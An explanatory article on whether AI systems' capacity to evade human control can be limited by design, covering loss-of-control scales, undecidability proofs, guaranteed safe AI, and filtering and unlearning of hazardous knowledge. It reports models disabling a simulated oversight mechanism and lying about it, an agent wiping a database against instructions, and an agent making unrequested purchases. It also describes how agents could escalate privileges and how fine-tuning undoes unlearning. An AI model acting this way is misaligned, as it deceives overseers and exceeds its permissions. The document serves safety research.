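# Can an AI system's capacity to evade human control be limited by design before it fully develops?

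## What does it mean to bound an AI system's capacity to evade control?

AI control is the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to monitor it, correct it, restrict it and shut it down. An ordinary computer program is not hard to control, because it cannot stop a programmer from fixing it when it misbehaves. Companies are now building AI systems that write software, operate computers and work through long tasks with little supervision. The skills that make such a system useful overlap with those it would need to hide what it does or to keep running after someone tries to stop it. Researchers disagree about whether developers can limit this capacity to evade control while they are still building the systems, or whether the limits will come too late.

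The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and it depends partly on how companies make them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a government summit, describes the process. A developer starts with a neural network, which is made of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, known as weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming, and the algorithm rewards outputs that people or automatic checks score well.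 Finally, the developer may connect the model to a web browser, a memory and a computer, so that it can act over many steps as an agent. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line at any stage, so a developer who wants to limit it has to do so indirectly, by choosing examples and rewards, or from outside, by choosing which tools and passwords the agent receives.

### Control, alignment and loss of control

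Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend. An aligned system does not try to evade control, but it is hard to know whether a system is aligned. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching that spot just as much as collecting the coin, so nobody could tell from the agent's good scores which of the two it had learned. People fall back on control when a system has learned the wrong goal. A misaligned system under firm control may be no more than a nuisance. An aligned system that nobody can stop may also do no harm, but nobody could make sure of that.

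Loss of control is a state in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Some definitions are much looser, such as the one in the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, which describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that, read literally, this has already happened. For example, a coding system wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Whether design can prevent loss of control is an open question only under the stricter definition, because mishaps of this size are already common.

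Researchers also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the system works against oversight, for instance by disabling a monitor or giving a false account of its actions. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions over to the system, come to rely on the results and stop checking them. Their skills may also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. The capacity to evade control matters chiefly in the active case, because a system doesn't need to evade people who have stopped checking it. But passive loss of control can make active loss of control easier, because people who hand over decisions usually hand over access as well.

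### One model in three settings

Suppose a company has trained a model and puts identical copies of it to work in different places.

One copy of an AI system can only receive typed questions and return text. It has no internet connection, no tools and no memory of earlier conversations. It also has no computer on which to use whatever it has learned about computer security. It can affect the world only through the person reading its answers, whom it might mislead or persuade, so its capacity to evade control is small but not zero.

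Another copy works on an office network, where it reads e-mail, runs programs and holds passwords to some of the firm's accounts. This access gives it ways to use the same knowledge. Stix and colleagues write that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials, for example, could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. They add that a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing. How much the copy could achieve depends on the firm's safeguards, such as activity logs, account limits and someone who reads the alerts.

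The last copy joins the AI company's research staff. It writes code for training the next model, runs experiments on the company's chips and perhaps helps maintain safeguards such as the monitors that watch other agents. A fault it introduced, accidentally or deliberately, could pass into the next model, and the people best placed to notice might be relying on its reports. Stix and colleagues class AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside military operations and critical infrastructure, partly out of concern that AI could speed up its own improvement.

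An AI system's capacity to evade control if it tried depends on its abilities, what it has access to and the safeguards around it. Copies of a model with the same weights can therefore differ in this capacity. A claim that a model "cannot escape" is incomplete unless it specifies the environment the model is in and the safeguards it would have to get past. The capacity can also grow overnight without new training, for example when a manager grants the system a password or cuts back a monitoring team.

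Bengio and colleagues list several abilities that could help an AI system evade control, including long-range planning, deception, persuasion, copying itself to new machines, and situational awareness, which means access to information about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. These terms describe the system's outputs and their effects and do not imply that it is conscious. Experts disagree about which combination of these abilities, and at what level, would be enough for loss of control.

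### Capacity and propensity

An AI system can have an ability and rarely use it, just as a bank cashier could walk off with the day's takings but almost never does. Propensity is how likely a system is to use an ability. Evaluators have to test for abilities and propensities in different ways. To measure an ability, they ask the system to do its best. To measure a propensity, they watch what it does in conditions close to ordinary use, when nobody has asked for the behaviour.

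Confusing what a system can do with what it tends to do leads to bad inferences. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. This is good evidence that the models had a simple form of the ability, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave under ordinary instructions. The opposite mistake is to treat a long record of good conduct as proof that a system is harmless, when the record covers only the settings the system has worked in so far.

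Active loss of control would require sufficient abilities, a propensity to use them and a setting that provides the opportunity. Removing any one of these would be enough in principle, but developers cannot be certain that they have done so. The propensity may also come from a person who instructs the system to undermine control, out of malice or a conviction that AI ought to be free of it. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, a system might still malfunction. A low propensity is therefore very valuable, but capacity still matters.

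### From the off switch to the control problem

Cutting the power is the oldest proposal for keeping machines under control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, that humanity would feel greatly humbled even if people kept thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing does not discuss in the quoted passage whether the switch would work. In another passage from 1951, included in the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

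In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that an off switch may not give people control over a machine that works faster than they can follow, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Programs that learned to play checkers could already outplay their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because the body sends back no report of its own position. Similarly, an operator with a working switch needs information about the machine to know when to use it. Wiener therefore wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. He doubted that a machine could be both fully obedient and fully intelligent: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." If people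 cannot intervene once a machine has started, he argued, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. In present terms, safety depends on alignment where control fails.

The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason for urgency in 1965, when he argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. An essay in Gizmodo observes that people who quote the line often leave out this condition. Good's hope that the machine would supply the means of its own control assumes that it is already docile. Anyone who now hopes that AI systems will do the safety research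 for their successors must make a similar assumption.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about systems that greatly exceed human ability in virtually every domain. John Danaher explains in a summary of the relevant chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Bostrom starts from a problem in economics in which an owner hires a manager who has different interests and knows things the owner does not. Bostrom divides the remedies for a machine manager into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at. Developers who choose capability control might box the system by restricting its physical and informational channels, stunt it with slow hardware and narrow data, or arrange its incentives so that cooperating always serves its goals. They might also set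 tripwires, which are tests that shut the project down if they detect an attempted breach or an unexpected new ability. Bostrom held that one kind of remedy or the other must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over anybody who tried to constrain it.

None of the capability methods satisfied Bostrom. A clever system might trick the human gatekeepers of its box. Stunting may leave developers with software too limited for anyone to want, or with a system still intelligent enough to overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that such methods mostly delay the problem, because somebody less careful may build an unrestrained system in the meantime. The guide also records two objections. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had neglected the ways people could cut the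 power by hand, if necessary at the power station. Kevin Kelly expected engineers simply to reprogram any system whose decisions they disliked. These objections are stronger than they may sound, because people handle nearly every faulty program in these ways. But they hold only as long as somebody notices the fault in time and can still reach the machine, and Wiener had already doubted that anyone would notice in time.

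### Where a bound could sit

A bound by design is a limit that developers set while they plan a system, train it or give it access, rather than after a failure. Bostrom's division is still a useful guide to the options, but its category of capability control includes both stunting, which limits a system's abilities, and boxing, which limits its access. The example of the identical copies shows why abilities and access should be treated separately.

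A bound on abilities leaves the system without some skill that evasion requires. Developers might filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or build a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. A bound on access leaves the skill in place but limits the system's opportunities to use it. Stix and colleagues mention a system that can read posts on a social media site but lacks permission to publish any, and they recommend granting only the access and permissions that a task requires. They favour this approach because people can decide about access today, while the dispute over which abilities are dangerous continues. They concede that it may not last. Broad access makes a system more useful, so the pressure to grant it will rise, and a more advanced system might persuade its users to grant more.

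A bound on motives aims mainly for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. If developers succeed, they reduce the system's propensity to evade control, but not its capacity to do so. Such a bound still belongs among the options because it might keep working in a system that could escape any form of containment.

### When is the capacity fully realised?

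Bostrom's argument treats full realisation as a threshold, below which the safeguards hold and above which a system could defeat them all. Full realisation can also be treated as a scale. Stix and colleagues offer a detailed one, though it grades outcomes, and a scale of capacities would be more useful here. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Twelve were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They rated each of the twelve by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

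The lowest degree is deviation, which covers small harms that people can easily contain, such as the wiped database and the unwanted purchase. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which Stix and colleagues took from a US government assessment of national-level threats and adjusted for inflation. The next degree is bounded loss of control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports barely function, and people recover slowly by taking systems offline. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in this range. The other four are strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, and all of them end in human extinction.

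The scale has three weaknesses. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for persistence as for severity, so their chart cannot show one varying without the other. The twelve scenarios are a sample of what writers have described in detail, which may differ a good deal from what is likely. And the researchers set aside human disempowerment as too uncertain, so a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important has no clear place on the scale. Still, the scale shows something the single threshold hides, which is that a system could have the capacity for a bounded loss of control well before it had the capacity for a strict one, so a limit that came too late to prevent the first might still prevent the second.

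Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could acquire for itself, enough ability and access to cause loss of control once misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. This fairly describes a fully realised capacity. The system may still be working well, and its overseers may have no particular reason to suspect that only its good behaviour now protects them.

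The window is the period in which people can still set effective bounds because systems cannot yet defeat them. It could stay open for a copy of a system that only answers typed questions long after it had closed for a copy used for research. It can narrow because abilities rise, access spreads or safeguards lapse. Some people expect bounds to arrive in time, arguing that the capacity to evade control grows in steps that people can observe and respond to while they still decide what each system may reach. Others expect bounds to come too late because, they argue, the dangerous abilities come with the useful ones, and competition drives companies to deploy such systems widely before anyone knows how to control them.

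## Can any design guarantee control?

A mathematical proof would give developers the strongest assurance that a limit built into an AI system will hold. Some computer scientists argue that no such proof is possible for advanced AI. If they are right, developers can't be certain that any limit will hold, however early they set it. The theorems they rely on are sound, and the oldest dates from the 1930s. But those theorems are about all possible programs at once, so they don't rule out a proof about the particular program a developer builds.

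### From the halting problem to harmful programs

Some programs finish and others run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that nobody can write a general test that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the program will halt. Suppose a programmer claims to have such a test. A rival can write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. It runs forever if the test predicts that it will halt, and halts if the test predicts that it will run forever, so the test is wrong about this program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no general test can solve it.

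In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to AI safety. They imagined a test that takes any program and its data and predicts whether running the program would harm people. A controller would let the program run only if the test predicted no harm. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that programmers could state precisely what they wanted to prevent. Their proof that no such test exists has four steps.

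1. Take any program T and ask whether it halts. T only calculates, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, carries out an action known to harm people.
3. The new program harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. A test that could always tell whether the new program is harmful could therefore always tell whether T halts. Turing proved that no test can do that, so there is no general test for harm.

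Alfonseca and colleagues extended the proof from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, and concluded that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let it act. This extension is weaker than the proof. A laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, but nobody has to solve the halting problem to know that a laptop with no network connection will not send e-mail. The result applies to AI only if harmful actions are within the machine's reach and can depend on calculations of any kind. Complete isolation would prevent the machine's calculations from leading to harmful actions, though Alfonseca and colleagues object that people would then lose the machine's benefits.

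A 1953 theorem by H. G. Rice extends the result from harm to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no general test can determine whether a program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs halt on the same inputs. There is no general test for alignment either, no matter how precise the definition.

The paper attracted wide press coverage when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* later published it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, that many popular summaries had presented the paper as proof that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences. On that reading, the paper would also count against the established field of formal verification, in which engineers prove that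 particular programs meet their specifications. They succeed for some programs, so the popular reading must contain an error.

### Is AI uncontrollable?

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the wider claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for a command, because it calculates that a workout would do them good. Yampolskiy argues that people can trade control for safety along this range but can never have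 both in full.

Yampolskiy offers a paradox against explicit control. An AI that receives the order "Disobey!" violates the order if it obeys and violates it if it disobeys, so complete obedience is impossible. The paradox is sound, but it does not prove much, because control does not require the system to make sense of every order. A passenger who has given a car a contradictory order can still use the brake. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved only without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions".

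Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. One theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must amount to a model of that system, and people cannot model a superintelligence. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem is about optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without a model of the weather.

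Yampolskiy's remaining claim is about how safe AI must be. He accepts that programmers can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that developers can make advanced AI safer. But he denies that they can make it completely safe, and he holds that anything less is insufficient when the possible loss is human extinction. Even if one agrees about the stakes, how much risk to tolerate is a question of judgement that can't be settled by proof. Yampolskiy also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimistic writer on AI risk, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute.

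### A checker that may decline to answer

Suppose a firm lets AI agents write small programs and wants none of these programs to send a message outside the office network. By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly sort all programs into those that might do so and those that never will. The firm's checker instead reads a program's text and returns "safe" if it contains no instruction for sending messages, or if every such instruction passes through a built-in filter that drops messages to outside addresses. Otherwise it returns "don't know", and the firm does not run the program.

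A program that adds up expense claims contains no sending instruction, so the checker returns "safe". It also returns "safe" for a program that mails reminders to staff through the filter. Another program searches the whole numbers for one with some rare property and, if it finds one, mails it to an outside mathematician without using the filter. This program has the same structure as the one in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, because it breaks the rule only if its search ends, and perhaps nobody knows whether it will. The checker returns "don't know". It also returns "don't know" for a harmless program that would send a message outside only if it found a number that is both odd and even.

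The checker is never wrong when it returns "safe". This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the checker leaves some programs unclassified. The firm loses some harmless programs as a result, though an agent can usually rewrite one of them to use the filter. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes such a checker, because it requires a method to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. If developers drop the second requirement and accept some needless refusals, the impossibility result no longer applies.

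The refusals may make a system less useful, however. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. It proves that, on these strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted to be safe and an AGI at once. The proof depends heavily on "never" and "always", and a system that fell slightly short of one definition could still be both very useful and very safe. But the result fits the example of the office checker, where the guarantee requires leaving some tasks undone.

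### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Since nobody can verify an arbitrary finished system, they argue, developers should build systems from the start using parts and operations they have already proved to have the required property. Combining these in ways that preserve the property yields infinitely many systems that also have it.

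Halting is the easiest property to preserve. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, notes that a simple neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, each of which finishes, so the network always halts. One could then in principle test every possible input, but this is infeasible in practice because an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A "judge" program examines the outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, regardless of what happens inside the network.

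This guarantee can fail once the network becomes an agent. An agent runs the model repeatedly and feeds each result into the next step, so it may never halt, and a judge that approves single outputs has not approved the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This design limits how long the agent can act, whatever its abilities. Whether an agent with goals of its own would let people stop it is a separate question, with its own theorems. Melo and colleagues note that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned but does not make it aligned. They also do not write the judge, which is the hardest part.

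### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to fill that gap is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

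For example, an AI system might decide how much electricity each power station should produce. The world model contains the physics of the grid and a range of possible demand. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The AI system proposes a plan, and the verifier looks for a proof that it meets this requirement for every level of demand in the range. If it finds none, a simpler backup controller takes over. One great attraction of the scheme is that nobody needs to trust the AI system or understand how it arrived at its plan.

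Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testing can only find the failures that testers think to look for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. Bridge engineering is a more hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

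The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan with a perfect safety proof will be safe over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% over a hundred steps but only 37% over a thousand. Even a small error in the model therefore weakens the guarantee substantially for an agent that acts all day.

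In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and ask for proofs about the deployed system itself. Each powerful program would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would not run any program without one. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. A complete checker for one widely used proof system takes about 300 lines of code. AI could therefore write both the programs and the proofs, as long as it never writes the checker. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They add that if no proof of safety exists, there is some way to violate safety, and a capable adversary may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs, although a flaw can be too obscure for any adversary to discover.

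### Specifying harm and verifying networks

The main objection is that nobody can write the specification outside a few well-defined domains. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this when discussing a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who takes it. Prohibiting only advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require reading beliefs out of a neural network, which nobody can do reliably. A measurable proxy for harm may work well until a system optimises for it, and then stop tracking actual harm. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. For example, an AI system might help a drug company with a harmless protein interaction, and a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction might emerge years later.

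World models have a similar problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs involving human biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could only threaten humanity if it could plan reliably in the real world, so accurate world models must be possible by the time that threat is possible. But such a model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form no human can read. Their better reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least forces people to write them down.

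Neural networks are also hard to verify. Großmann cites results showing that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verification is far harder for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that particular networks may be easy to check. Nobody has shown that frontier models are among the easy ones, and Tegmark and Omohundro doubt it. They expect that the powerful systems people can prove safe will generally not be neural networks.

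These objections count more heavily against a guarantee of harmlessness than against a guarantee of control. The specification "This chip stops working after thirty days unless its owner renews the licence" requires no theory of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar targets, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in one place or have a remote off switch. They think these may be feasible even if the more ambitious proposals fail. Limits on access are therefore much better candidates for proof than limits on motives, but they still leave gaps. A proof about a login system does not cover an employee whom the AI system persuades to log in on its behalf, and a proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting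 the physics of the chips.

### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

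In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to its funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is paying teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then attacks the software. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. The part of guaranteed safe AI that is advancing is therefore the hardening of the computers around an AI system. The programme's current agenda does not include proofs about the frontier models themselves.

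### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to be scarce because experts had to write them by hand, at enormous cost. AI is removing that obstacle. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI was given a specification and had to write both the program and its proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The proof checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, so it matters little if the AI is unreliable or even hostile.

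Even a flawless proof doesn't help if the specification leaves something out. Suppose that somebody asks for a program to sort a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could supply a flawless proof that it does. Anyone can spot this omission and add that the output must contain the same items as the input. But nobody has a complete list of what to add to a requirement such as "the agent does not interfere with its overseers". An agent that leaves every monitor running but floods them with misleading reports might satisfy a careless version. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and their assumptions, and the programme spends part of its money on helping people write and audit them. AI can help with this by proposing clauses and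 searching for counterexamples. But no checker can detect a missing clause, so people who rely on AI for this work have to trust it again, which the proofs were meant to make unnecessary.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make neural networks verifiable, because a network that learned from examples may lack the property its developers want, and even a perfect prover cannot prove something false. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They worry that only a system at the level of AGI could do this for its own knowledge, which may be too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a second AI system study the first from outside.

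### What the theorems settle about timing

The undecidability of the halting problem, proved in 1936, applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these will not cause a catastrophe. Because the result does not depend on how capable a system is, the proof cannot show when it will be too late to set effective bounds, or that it is too late already. Greater ability still matters, because a capable system looking for a gap that no proof covers might find one that an ordinary user may never stumble on.

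Provably bounded systems exist among all possible programs, but the replies also do not show that a company will build one good enough to compete, or choose to deploy it, before less constrained systems can defeat their safeguards. Ammann lists among the programme's open questions whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. That depends on how the models turn out and what their developers do in the meantime, which computability theory does not address.

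## Can a capable system lack the means to evade control?

Developers can limit an AI system without proving anything about it. A system can't use a skill it never learned or send a file over a network it isn't connected to. Both kinds of limit work to some extent. Researchers have kept specialised knowledge out of models, and any company can decide which accounts an agent may use. But the skills and access a system would need to evade control are often the same ones it needs for its job, and the overlap grows as the job becomes more ambitious.

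### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model learns most of its facts from pretraining text, so the obvious way to keep it from learning about a subject is to remove text about that subject before training. Developers use automatic filters to do this because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology relevant to weapons. Their filter first searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then selects which of the remaining documents to discard. The whole process uses less than 1% of the computation that training requires. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version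 that discards every document the blocklist catches, which is about 8% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered text. On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore made harder versions, including one in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects were nearly the same as the unfiltered model's.

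Filtering makes the missing knowledge harder to restore, but doesn't prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models, or trained them further, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. They did this over 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They think the main obstacle is finding good text to train on. The hazardous-biology documents and tests they used had cost their creators more than $200,000.

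Filtering also failed when the model could read the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they lacked the facts but could still understand a passage about them. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

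O'Brien and colleagues were worried about people who misuse a model, and they point out that a person with a search tool could find the same passages without the model's help. That point offers no reassurance about a system that evades control, because the system itself would use whatever it found. If a developer filters out documents about its own security, for example, an agent with a web browser or access to the company's files may still come across the same information. Such a filter therefore depends on limiting what the agent can access.

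### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering training data can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Unlearning attempts to do this by adjusting the model's weights. The crudest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse so that the model becomes worse at predicting hazardous text. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. The model's score on hazardous biology fell to 25%, no better than guessing. But its general knowledge score also fell, from 82% to 28%, and its school mathematics score fell from 86% to zero.

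A more careful method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. As a model reads a passage, each layer turns the text into a list of numbers. RMU adjusts the weights so that hazardous text produces numbers close to a fixed random pattern, while ordinary text produces nearly the same numbers as before. Later layers then receive little usable information about hazardous text. Jin and colleagues used RMU to cut Qwen3.5's biology score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left its general knowledge intact.

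The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. The biology score went back up to 78.3%. Since the new training contained so little biology, most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights after unlearning, which had mainly made it harder to retrieve. Hazardous and ordinary knowledge share the same weights, so later training on ordinary material can restore access to hazardous knowledge.

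O'Brien and colleagues saw the same thing with circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' knowledge. The fragility of unlearning is a serious weakness in a safeguard, because developers and their customers often fine-tune models and could undo the limit without meaning to. They might not notice unless they repeated the original test.

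### Confining knowledge to removable parts

If a network kept all its hazardous knowledge in one place, a developer could remove that part. Networks don't normally store knowledge this way, but training can push them towards it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject before training begins. When the training text is labelled "biology", the algorithm adjusts only the reserved part. For some of the text that is clearly about other subjects, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

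This method handles mislabelled documents, which are common, better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would keep more useful text but also let through more hazardous text, which the model would then learn from. In Shilov and colleagues' method, the reserved part of the network begins to specialise early, and after that even unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes that part. They demonstrated this by training a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. About 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled, but the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from one million.

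Shilov and colleagues also trained a model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. In later training, it needed 92 million tokens of biology, mixed with an equal amount of text on other subjects, before it predicted biology as well as an unrestricted model. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Their method resisted this retraining as well as a strict filter did and slowed training by about 6%. But their largest model had only 254 million weights, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of some current models, and they measured how well it predicted biology text, not whether it could do anything dangerous.

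Jin and colleagues apply a similar idea to existing large models. Many current models are a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to every layer, then train the router to send hazardous text to them and the old experts to work without them. They then delete the new experts and use a light round of RMU to reduce any hazardous knowledge that remains. Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on hazardous biology with the extra experts and 32.4% without them. In a control experiment on another model, deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts made almost no difference, so the knowledge had moved to the new experts.

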